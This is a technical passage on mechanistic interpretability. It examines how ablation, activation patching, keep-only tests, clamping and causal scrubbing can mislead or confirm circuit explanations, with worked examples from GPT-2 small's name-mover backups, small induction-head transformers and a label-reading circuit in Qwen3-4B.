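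The three name-mover heads in GPT-2 small are the best-documented case of needed components that appear unnecessary. Gong and colleagues measured the model's preference for the correct name as a logit margin, which is 2.57 in the intact model. They then removed either the name movers alone, the eight heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as their backups alone, or both groups together.

| Heads removed | Sum of the drops when each head is removed alone | Drop when all are removed together |
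|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group alone reduces the margin by about a tenth, and removing both reduces it by half. The joint drop is 1.9 times the sum of the single drops, while for random sets of the same size the joint drop and the sum were about equal. The interaction between the two groups is $1.30 - 0.28 - 0.30 = 0.72$, which is larger than either group's own effect.

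Gong and colleagues also tracked direct contributions to the margin. Removing the name movers eliminated a contribution of 2.52. The contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the model's other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to 0.39. The other heads therefore compensated for slightly more of the loss than the backups did, although some of both changes may be rescaling. To check that the backups' response mattered, the researchers removed the name movers and held the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57.

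A score computed for each head in the intact model can miss a backup completely, as Gong and colleagues prove with a small constructed network. Its logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \left[q + (1-q)\,a_b\right] w$$

Here $w$ is the contribution that produces the answer, $q$ is 1 while the primary part is present and 0 once it is removed, and $a_b$ is the activity of a backup $b$, normally 1. A third component $n$ is equally active but has no effect on the logits.

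| Removed | Multiple of $w$ in the output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| $b$ | 1 |
| $n$ | 1 |
| Primary part | 1 |
| Primary part and $b$ | 0 |
| Primary part and $n$ | 1 |

In the intact network, $b$ and $n$ have the same activity, and removing either changes nothing. Their gradients don't differ either, because the output's sensitivity to $a_b$ is $(1-q)w$, which is zero while the primary part is present. Any score that uses only these facts must rank $b$ and $n$ equally, because they differ only after the primary part is removed.

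Conditional co-ablation therefore measures every candidate twice. With $z_M$ for the logits after removing a set $M$, and $S$ for the primary set, the score of a candidate $u$ is

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}\left(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\right) - \mathcal{E}\left(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}\right)$$

The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits as the variance of the change across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. If every logit moves by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same and $\mathcal{E}$ is zero. The subtraction removes the head's importance in the intact model, so a high score means the head matters more once the primary set is missing.

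Testing pairs of components isn't always enough. Suppose two primary parts and a backup can each produce the answer unaided. Removing any one or two of them has no effect, so every pairwise interaction is zero, but removing all three destroys the answer. Measuring the backup's effect after both primary parts are removed reveals its role. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a candidate's effect on the logits is the sum of its interactions with every subset of the primary set, including interactions of three or more parts. In GPT-2 small, these larger interactions seem to matter little, since a version limited to pairs did almost as well, though it needed twice as many runs.

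The researchers ranked the 141 heads outside the primary set and checked how high the eight documented backups placed. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ordinary single ablation and 0.665 for the best score computed on the intact model. Measuring heads only after removing the name movers, without the subtraction, gave 0.758.

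Gong and colleagues tested whether any damage of similar size would bring out the same heads. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the margin, change in the logits and depth in the network. With these sets as the primary set, the AUC averaged 0.40 on new prompts, so the result depends on which heads are removed. Rescaling doesn't explain the result either, because the AUC rose to 0.983 when the researchers held the normalisation factors at their intact values.

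Despite an AUC of 0.941, the ranking places only four of the eight backups in its top eight heads and six in its top 20. Another measure, based on whether a head's activity rises and falls with that of the name movers, reached 0.93 without removing anything. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers scores for single components, not comparisons between them. However, heads chosen by this measure were a poorer substitute for the documented backups in a knockout.

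The method has less support outside this circuit. Gong and colleagues compared its scores with how much repair each head did in 12 tests on four kinds of circuit. The rank correlation was positive in 11 tests but averaged only 0.12. The method also requires a researcher to specify the primary heads. Specifying just one of the three name movers gave an AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to all three lowered it to 0.74.

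### Unused pathways make a part look responsible

The opposite error occurs when an intervention activates a pathway that the network normally doesn't use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes a version of this error in tests that replace a network's activity along one direction with its activity on another input. If the output changes to the answer for the other input, the direction seems to carry the relevant information.

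Suppose a network should return its input, a number $x$. Its three hidden units have values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. Unit 1 tracks the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 could affect the output, but its value is always zero. Unit 3 alone produces the output. The next table shows what happens when the input is 1 and a researcher patches in activity from a run with input 5.

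| Replaced part | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The direction (1, 1, 0) combines units 1 and 2, which do nothing, yet replacing the activity along it works as well as replacing unit 3. The two runs differ by 4 in unit 1. Because the direction weights both units equally, the replacement splits this difference between them. Unit 2 gets a value of 2, which it never has in normal use, and the output weight doubles it to 4.

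Ablation leads to the same wrong conclusion. Deleting the activity along (1, 1, 0) changes the hidden units from $(x, 0, x)$ to $(x/2, -x/2, x)$, so the output is $-x + x = 0$ for every input. The direction therefore appears necessary, although the network would work perfectly without either of the first two units.

Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in a feed-forward block of GPT-2 small, on the name-completion task. They split it into a part that changes the block's output and a part that doesn't. If a direction really carries the information, replacing only the first part should still work, but here that removed most of the effect.

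In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues argued that this definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations that most people would accept. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

A network that adds two numbers shows how a good explanation can fail the splitting test. One unit holds $a$, another holds $b$, and the output is $a + b$. In one run $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, and in the other $a = 4$ and $b = 1$. Copying the first unit's value from the second run into the first gives $4 + 3 = 7$, as it should if that unit holds $a$. But the output weights read only the sum, which is 5 in both runs. The readable part of the first unit's direction is therefore the same in both, and replacing it alone has no effect.

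More varied inputs would distinguish this case from the three-unit network. If $a$ changes while $b$ stays at 3, the sum changes too, and the adder's first unit passes the test. In the three-unit network, no input changes unit 2. Before calling a direction an illusion, a researcher can therefore check whether the readable part varies across a wide range of normal inputs.

### Can a keep-only test on weight directions fail in the same way?

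A keep-only test on weight directions can activate a route that the intact network doesn't use. The test doesn't bring in activity from another input, but deleting weights can put the rest of the network into a state that it never reaches when the network is intact.

Attention can easily make a minor pathway look important when it is tested alone, because positions compete for a fixed total of attention. Suppose one direction in an attention matrix gives position 3 a score of 10 and another gives position 6 a score of 5, while the other seven positions score zero. In the intact network, position 6 gets 0.7 per cent of the attention. If a researcher keeps only the second direction, it gets 95 per cent. The rebuilt network may then solve the probe by copying from position 6, which the trained network hardly does. δ is a milder example. It recalls pairs almost perfectly on its own, but lookup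 has more effect on the output in the full model.

A knockout shows the error in the attention example, because deleting the second direction from the intact network would change the attention weights by less than one percentage point. A researcher can also check whether the second head uses position 6 by reading those weights in the intact network.

Projecting the weights onto fixed patterns can also cause errors, in a way that more closely resembles the subspace illusion. δ is the average of 16 entries, one for each common token. Suppose eight entries in a network are 0.8 and the other eight are zero. The network has memorised half of the associations, and its recall weights alone would score about 0.5. The projection sets all 16 entries to 0.4, and the rebuilt network scores 1.

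In that case, the strength of the learned entries would spread to unlearned ones, much as the activity of unit 1 spread to unit 2. The score of 0.99 for δ in the model of Musat and colleagues can't rule out such an effect. Keeping the 16 trained entries unchanged, instead of replacing them with their average, would show how many associations the network has stored.

### Rival circuits can pass the same test

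Even without backup components or unused pathways, the result of a successful test may fit several explanations. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the available data could in principle determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. They used Boolean functions and networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation.

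The explanation was not unique at any stage. Several different circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit could be interpreted as several algorithms. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network led to the same problem, because several algorithms matched the network's internal states and one algorithm could match different subspaces. Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not always be necessary, since an explanation that predicts a network's behaviour and helps people control it could be good enough for many purposes. But researchers who ask which circuit produces an ability are looking for a unique answer.

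Two descriptions of the lookup circuit, "copy what followed the earlier occurrence of the query" and "copy what followed its most recent occurrence", give the same answers on the ICL probe as long as the query appears only once among the pairs. No number of these ordinary probe sequences can show which description is right, if either is. The two would give different answers on the sequence *c d, a b, a e, a*. In the idealised network, both *b* and *e* follow a perfect match, so their logits are equal and neither description is quite right.

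Musat and colleagues studied rival circuits directly in their three-layer transformers. The next table lists the three possible induction circuits. Primes distinguish directions with similar functions in different places.

| Circuit | Attend to the previous token | Match the query | Read out the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1 and 2 | α | β | γ |
| Layers 1 and 3 | α | β′ | γ′ |
| Layers 2 and 3 | α′ | β″ | γ′ |

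They trained several thousand of these networks on sequences of rare tokens, so that memory could not help. After every training step they deleted everything except the seven directions in the table. β and β″ started at random values between 0 and 0.6, and the other directions started at zero. Training stopped when the loss fell below 0.5, or after 12,000 steps.

Each trained network was rebuilt three times, each time with only one circuit's three directions, and the circuit with the lowest loss on a fixed batch of sequences was named the winner. Using the same batch for every network makes the comparison fair, but one of the three losses is always the lowest, so the rule picks a single winner even when no circuit, or more than one, is responsible for the learning.

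The next table shows three invented networks that would all get the same label. With 32 tokens in the vocabulary, guessing uniformly gives a loss of $\ln 32 \approx 3.47$.

| Network | Full loss | Layers 1 and 2 only | Layers 1 and 3 only | Layers 2 and 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One circuit does all the work | 0.45 | 0.45 | 3.47 | 3.47 |
| Two circuits share the work | 0.45 | 1.57 | 1.73 | 3.47 |
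| No circuit has formed | 3.46 | 3.46 | 3.47 | 3.47 |

In the second network, the circuit in layers 1 and 2 adds 2.1 to the right token's logit and the circuit in layers 1 and 3 adds 1.9. Together they add 4, which gives a loss of 0.45, but neither circuit alone comes close to that loss. Under the rule, the circuit in layers 1 and 2 still wins. Musat and colleagues acknowledge that a network may converge to a composition of circuits, but they have no label for one. Publishing all three losses next to the full network's would distinguish these cases.

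Sharing α makes such mixtures more likely. Once α has grown, it supplies the record of the previous token to both circuits that use layer 1, and their matching directions are in different layers, so they don't interfere with each other. Musat and colleagues call these two circuits cooperative and say this is why the boundary between their regions of starting values is blurred. The labelling rule could add to the blur, because if many networks near the boundary use both circuits about equally, small differences between training runs will determine which circuit gets the label.

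Because the circuits share directions, the size of α can't show which of the two layer-1 circuits a network uses. Knocking out a whole circuit is misleading for the same reason.

| Directions removed | Complete circuits that remain |
|---|---|
| α, β, γ | Layers 2 and 3 |
| α, β′, γ′ | None |
| α′, β″, γ′ | Layers 1 and 2 |
| β, γ | Layers 1 and 3, layers 2 and 3 |
| β′ | Layers 1 and 2, layers 2 and 3 |
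| α′, β″ | Layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3 |

The circuit in layers 1 and 3 shares α with one rival and γ′ with the other. Removing all three of its directions therefore stops lookup in every network, including networks that never used this circuit. Removing only β′ tests the circuit and leaves both rivals intact. The table's rows for β, γ and for α′, β″ show the directions that are unique to each rival.

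### Which errors a two-layer model can have

A model with two layers and one head per layer can't contain a rival or backup induction head, because its two heads form only one pair. The model of Musat and colleagues also has no layer normalisation, which could rescale the remaining signal after an ablation, and no feed-forward blocks, whose neurons could cancel less than they did before the ablation.

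A keep-only test on it can still activate unused pathways, as with δ, because this requires only competition for attention or between logits.

A single matrix could also contain backups. Suppose two patterns in the second attention matrix each add 6 to the correct position's score, and the other eight positions score zero. Together the patterns direct nearly 100 per cent of the attention to the correct position, and either one alone directs 98 per cent. Removing one would hardly affect accuracy, and a researcher might conclude that the network didn't need it. The second pattern could be in the remainder $R$, which the 28 directions don't describe.

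Recall has more obvious candidates for a backup. Besides δ, the output matrix has three directions that apply the pattern $C$ to what the heads have copied. If a head attends partly to the query, one of these directions can also raise the logit of the memorised partner. These three directions grew much less than α, β and γ, but δ is probably small too, so even a weak backup could matter.

The published table cannot show whether backups of this kind exist, and they could not have affected its keep-only scores. Each keep-only row deletes $R$ and the 24 other directions, so nothing was left to compensate when α, β or γ was missing. Backups would matter in knockouts. For β, a conditional test needs four scores on the ICL probe: for the full network, without β, without $R$, and without both. If removing $R$ does little damage while β is present but much more after β is removed, $R$ contains a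 backup for the matching step.

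## Confirming a circuit by means other than ablation

An ablation score depends partly on how the remaining parts behave after the deletion, so researchers can also check a proposed circuit in other ways. They can train a network with only the proposed parts, change how fast one part learns, look for the information each part should carry, or build the circuit from scratch. If the results agree with those of a keep-only test, that test's score is less likely to be a side effect of the deletion.

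### Training with only four directions

Musat and colleagues let only four numbers, α, β, γ and δ, change during training, instead of 49,152. They did this by deleting everything else after every step. Lookup and recall still developed much as in ordinary training, though the comparison used only one random seed.

The keep-only test shows that these directions are sufficient for the two tasks with the coefficients learned in ordinary training. Constrained training shows that gradient descent can also find suitable coefficients when restricted to these directions.

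A circuit can be enough to perform a task without being enough to learn it. For example, a network with two weights, $x$ and $y$, and a loss of $(1 - xy)^2$ solves its task perfectly when both weights are 1. But the gradient is $-2y(1-xy)$ for $x$ and $-2x(1-xy)$ for $y$. Both are zero when the weights are zero, so training that starts there never changes the weights.

A short calculation for the idealised network, not taken from the paper, suggests how the lookup circuit avoids this problem, even though β has no effect on the answer without γ, and α has none without β. With uniform attention, the second head copies an average of the prompt. The prompt contains the right answer and excludes most of the vocabulary, so γ grows. The record at the answer's position contains more of the query token than the average record does (0.25 compared with 0.16 if the pair is at positions 3 and 4). Once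 γ is positive, attending to records with more of the query token helps, so β grows. A positive β makes it useful for the first head to attend to the previous token, so α grows too.

Some parts of a network help a circuit form but play no role in the finished circuit. Gibson, Cui and Reddy describe an example in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which the next state depends only on the current one. They simplified the model to eight weights, plus a learned preference in each layer for looking back particular distances, and it still learned an induction head suddenly, as the full model did. Early in training, a route that carries the first head's output straight to the prediction is the main cause of the initial growth in attention to the previous state, but the finished induction head doesn't use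 this route. When the researchers removed its early effect by redrawing the second-to-last state of each sequence, attention to the previous state grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it. A keep-only test on the finished network would correctly leave this route out, but a network trained without it would probably form the induction head more slowly.

Musat and colleagues call the induction head a "winning ticket", a term for a small part of a randomly initialised network that, when trained alone, learns as well as the whole network. They chose the four directions from a completed training run, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have chosen them in advance. A useful control would constrain training to other sets of four directions. Of the 20,475 possible sets, only the 25 that contain α, β and γ should allow the network to learn lookup. Testing 100 randomly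 chosen sets would take under two hours.

### How memory should slow the learning of lookup

The theorem of Musat and colleagues about memory and lookup also leads to a prediction about timing. Memory multiplies the expected gradient for lookup by $f_r + (1 - f_r) f_v$, where $f_r$ is the fraction of rare tokens and $f_v$ is how often a common token precedes something other than its usual partner. The proof writes the gradient on one sequence as

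$$\nabla_{\text{ICL}}\mathcal{L} = \sum_x (p_x - y_x)\, J_x$$

where $p_x$ is the model's probability for token $x$, and $y_x$ is 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other token. $J_x$ is how fast the logit for $x$ changes as the lookup circuit grows. Memory changes the probabilities but not $J_x$, and its effect depends on the query:

- If the query is common and its usual partner is the answer, memory already gives that answer a probability near 1. Every $p_x - y_x$ is then close to zero, and the gradient almost disappears.
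- If the query is rare, δ adds nothing to the logits, so the gradient stays the same.
- If the query is common but has an unusual partner in the prompt, memory favours a wrong token. The right answer still has a low probability, and in a large vocabulary the gradient hardly changes.

With $f_v = 0$, the factor is 0.9 when 90 per cent of tokens are rare ($f_r = 0.9$) and 0.1 when 10 per cent are ($f_r = 0.1$). If the factor applied throughout training, memory would make lookup take about 1.1 times as many steps in the first case and ten times as many in the second. Unusual partners reduce the delay because they make memory wrong more often, which leaves more errors for lookup to correct. With $f_r = 0.1$, raising $f_v$ to 0.5 raises the factor to 0.55.

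Memory in the published network is probably too weak for the theorem to apply closely, since δ would have to be about 9, not 0.43, for the error term that depends on it to fall to 0.01. The proof also assumes that the query's usual partner appears in no other pair in the prompt. Without this assumption, Musat and colleagues find a further error of order $n(1-f_r)/|\mathcal{V}^c|$, where $n$ is the number of pairs and $|\mathcal{V}^c|$ the number of common tokens. For four pairs and 16 common tokens, this is 0.025 when $f_r = 0.9$ and 0.225 when $f_r = 0.1$. These are only orders of magnitude, but 0.225 is more than twice the predicted factor of 0.1, so the prediction is least precise for data on which memory should matter most.

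Comparing networks trained on different data mixes can't isolate the effect of memory, because the data change too. A more direct test would be to train two networks on the same data with $f_r = 0.1$, one normally and one with δ deleted after every step. If memory delays lookup, the network without δ should learn lookup much sooner. The three other output directions that use the pattern $C$ would also have to be deleted, because the network might use them to memorise instead.

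### Changing how one circuit learns

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh et al., 2024) describes experiments that "clamp" part of a network, fixing its activity throughout training while the rest learns. The method is inspired by optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to control chosen neurons. Singh and colleagues used it to identify three sub-circuits whose interaction produces the sudden drop in loss when an induction head forms. Ablating the finished network could show that it needs all three, but not which of them had delayed the others. In the small transformer, the equivalent experiment would be to hold α at its final value from the first step and see how soon β and γ grow.

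Gibson and colleagues used this kind of intervention to study competition between circuits. Each training sequence came from one of $K$ Markov chains, each with its own table of transition probabilities between ten states. The model had two layers, each with attention and a feed-forward block (MLP). It could predict the next state either by counting what had followed the current state earlier in the sequence or by identifying the chain and using its memorised table.

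To find the circuits, the researchers recorded the vector that passed along each connection, replaced one vector at a time with its average over a batch, and measured how much the predictions changed. For the counting strategy, this revealed an induction head that ran mainly through the first MLP, although an induction head doesn't need one. The memorising circuit was different. Its first attention layer and first MLP turn each pair of neighbouring states into a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$. The second attention layer averages these vectors, and the second MLP combines the average with the current state $s_n$ to predict the next one:

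$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat{\pi}_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

When Gibson and colleagues restricted networks to the traced circuits, the networks kept much of their performance, but only after minor changes to the circuits. Those changes weaken the evidence, because adding or removing connections until a circuit works is another form of selection.

The memorising circuit stores its tables in the weights but uses the rest of the sequence to choose one. To test this, the researchers took the average $\varphi$ from a sequence produced by chain B and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from chain A. The network then predicted according to B's table. δ, by contrast, gives the same answer to a query whatever comes before it. The memorising circuit therefore doesn't do in-weights learning in the sense of δ, and a result about this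 circuit doesn't transfer directly to δ.

Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorised them, and networks trained on more developed an induction head. Among 64 networks trained on $K = 94$ chains with different random seeds, some formed an induction head early and others never did. This pattern suggests that memorisation and the induction head compete during training, and that a small early lead decides which one the network learns. Alternatively, the boundary at about 94 chains may mark the number of tables the network can store.

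Gibson and colleagues tested the race between memorisation and the induction head by weakening the gradient on the first layer's attention to the previous state. This slowed the induction head's growth and roughly doubled the boundary. A limit on storage can't explain the shift, because the change didn't affect the network's capacity or its calculations on a given input. Speeding up memorisation by telling the second MLP which chain had produced the sequence raised the boundary about tenfold. That result is harder to interpret because the task also becomes easier when the network doesn't have to work out the chain itself. Both results come from four seeds.

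The memorising circuit in the formula above uses pairs of states, so it also depends on the slowed attention. Near the boundary, however, the induction head competes with an earlier form of memorising, which recognises chains from the frequencies of single states and does not use the previous state. The intervention therefore slows only the induction head in the competition it was meant to test, although it would probably also slow the later change to pair-based memorising.

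Blocking a circuit throughout training can have a different result from removing it afterwards. When the researchers forced the second attention layer to attend uniformly, it could not form an induction head, but networks with a residual stream of about 100 dimensions still learned to predict chains they had never seen. They did this by putting the transition statistics into the average $\varphi$. An induction head can therefore be necessary in a finished network even though training could have produced the same ability without one.

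### Looking for the predicted information

Researchers can also test an explanation of a circuit by comparing what it predicts the parts compute with the quantities inside the network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did so in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Their small transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113. It first memorised its training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, began to answer new ones correctly. They found that the trained network represents numbers as sines and cosines at a few key frequencies and combines them using trigonometric identities.

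Nanda and colleagues then measured the network's loss throughout training with only the key frequencies kept (restricted loss) and with only those frequencies removed (excluded loss). The restricted loss started to fall long before the network could answer new examples. Over the same period, the excluded loss on the training examples rose, which shows that the network relied increasingly on the key frequencies. The circuit therefore formed gradually, although the network's ability to answer new examples appeared suddenly.

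The two losses correspond to a keep-only test and a knockout, repeated at many points in training. The published ablations of the two-layer model were run only on the fully trained network. Running the αβγ test every ten steps would show whether the three directions could already do lookup before the full network's ICL accuracy rose.

*Causal Scrubbing* (Lawrence Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2022) introduced a way to test a more detailed claim about what an activation represents. The researcher replaces an activation with one from another input that the explanation treats as equivalent. In the small transformer, the first head's record at position 4 should matter only because it identifies the token at position 3. Replacing it with a record of the same token from another sequence should then leave the answer unchanged. If the answers get worse, the record must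 contain something else that the network uses, such as information about other tokens.

Passing the test is weaker evidence for an explanation than failing it is against one. An explanation under which two activations are equivalent only when the whole inputs are identical would always pass, because every activation would be replaced with an identical one. A good explanation has to allow many replacements that change the activations without hurting the model's performance.

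Gao and Gao give a clear example of a replacement test that can't fail. They propose that a language model uses "writer" and "reader" heads to label a new sentence from labelled examples. In their account, writer heads store the class of each example sentence at the position of its label. At the end of the prompt, reader heads compare the new sentence's class with the stored classes and copy the matching labels. The score is the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, measured in nats. A margin of 2 nats means the correct label is about seven times as likely as the other.

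Swapping the two labels throughout a prompt changed the margin by −7.18 nats in Qwen3-4B. Gao and Gao then copied the keys and values at every label position, in every layer, from the swapped prompt into the original. This reproduced the change exactly, but even an untrained transformer would give that result. The two prompts differ only at the label positions, so once those keys and values match, every other position must compute the same thing as in the swapped prompt.

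Copying only the values of eight readers accounted for −2.16 nats of the change, while copying only their keys had an effect of +0.56, in the wrong direction. In another experiment, the researchers kept the labels but replaced one example with a sentence of the opposite class. This changed the margin by −2.87 nats, of which the eight readers' keys accounted for −0.55 and their values for +0.10. Replacing the example with a different sentence of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08. The readers therefore use values for the label's identity and keys for the sentence's class, as the explanation predicts.

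### Rebuilding the circuit

Gao and Gao also tested whether the heads they named could produce the behaviour alone. They kept 79 of Qwen3-4B's 1,152 heads, along with the late MLPs, and replaced the output of every other head with its output on a similar prompt. The next table gives the resulting margins, calculated from the changes they report.

| Heads kept | Labels such as "foo" | Rarer labels such as "zorp" |
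|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Random heads, about as many | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| 189 random heads | −0.09 | 0.16 |

The 79 heads preserved 49 per cent of the margin for labels like "foo" and 59 per cent for labels like "zorp", far more than random heads did. The larger set, which includes 110 heads that mattered when the labels were meaningful words, more than doubled the full model's margin, so it isn't faithful to that model. Gao and Gao call the circuit complete in the layers where the mechanism operates. They attribute the excess to the removal of "brake" heads, which push against the answer, but a faithful circuit would have to include those heads.

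The replacements affected only the last position of the prompt. Elsewhere the model ran normally and could use all its heads to store the examples, so the test covers only how the model reads the stored labels. The result also depends on the replacement values. When these were averages over ordinary text, the named heads did no better than random heads or no heads. In an earlier version, the values came from the same prompt with a different pair of labels, which made the 79 heads appear to beat the intact model by 0.49 nats on labels like "foo". After Gao and Gao corrected this mistake, the heads fell 0.28 nats short of the intact model.

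Knockouts with random controls supported some of the named groups better than others. Removing 20 readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. Removing 24 brakes raised it by 1.39, compared with 0.22 for random heads. But removing six named writers did no more damage than removing six random heads. About twenty heads share the writing and none accounts for more than 5 per cent of the effect, so this result doesn't show that the six are irrelevant, but the evidence for writing has to come from another kind of test. On tasks the model couldn't do, such as classifying words by parity, the researchers inserted the class information by hand at the label positions and in the query, and accuracy rose from 50 to 71 per cent.

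They then set the weights of a three-layer attention-only transformer by hand. The first layer stores each sentence's class and detects repeated labels, the second turns the repeats into a "gate" signal, and the third reads the matching labels. When no label repeats, the readers attend mostly to the first position, where there is nothing useful to copy. On prompts with repeated labels, the margin was 0.83. Removing the repeat detector lowered it to 0.39, and adding the gate signal back raised it to 0.84. Removing the writers reduced it to zero.

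A network with hand-set weights shows that a design can work, but not that training would produce it. Gao and Gao therefore trained a four-layer transformer with 3.4 million parameters on an artificial version of the task. It developed stored classes and one or two readers, but no gate. In its training data, looking up the answer was correct whether or not labels repeated, so a gate would have been useless. They then changed the data so that the answer was unpredictable whenever no label repeated. Four of five networks learned this task, and all four had margins of about 9 nats on prompts with repeated labels and 2 nats on prompts without.

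The new training data rewarded a signal for repetition, so one had to appear, and its form is better evidence for the proposed gate than its existence. In three of the four networks, pushing the activations along a single direction changed the margin by at least 3 nats more than a random push did, though in two of those three this worked only for opening the gate or only for closing it.

The theory already determines the patterns, so setting the two-layer model's weights by hand would require choosing only four coefficients. If several sets of large coefficients all gave an ICL accuracy of about 0.75, that accuracy would be due to the circuit's design rather than the particular values learned in training.

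### Predictions that failed

A correct prediction supports an explanation more strongly if it could have been wrong. Gao and Gao wrote down some of their predictions before collecting the data, and they report several that failed.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| A formula for the readers' attention, fitted to prompts with 12 examples, would have a median error below 0.07 with 18 examples | 0.15 in Qwen3-4B and 0.13 in Llama-3.2-3B |
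| Removing the seven late heads with the largest direct effects would lower the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats | A fall of 0.16, with a 95 per cent interval that includes zero |
| Fine-tuning on prompts with many examples would strengthen the brakes | Removing the brakes raised the margin by 1.32 nats, compared with 1.44 after fine-tuning on few examples |
| At most ten more late heads would matter when the labels were meaningful words | 37 did |
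| The brakes' total effect would keep growing with model size | It rose from 0.8 to 3.8 nats between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, then fell to 3.3 at 8 billion |

The attention formula's failure led to a correction of the account. The formula implies that a reader's total attention to matching labels grows with their number, but in longer prompts it hardly grew. One reader gave 0.18 of its attention to six matching labels and 0.19 to nine, so adding labels mostly divided the same attention among more of them. The formula also worked for prompts with fewer matching labels than those used to fit it, but it can't describe how the models use longer prompts.

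Another experiment tested why there are so many readers. No head adds more than about 0.2 nats directly to the answer, so the models might need many readers to produce a large enough effect. If so, amplifying a few readers should compensate for removing the others. Removing 17 of the 20 readers lowered the margin by 0.89 nats on labels like "zorp". Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four reduced this drop only to 0.46 nats, and multiplying it by eight gave a worse result. The other readers must supply information that these three lack. The readers in the hand-set network all follow the same rule, so it reproduces the lookup but not the differences between readers that the trained model depends on.
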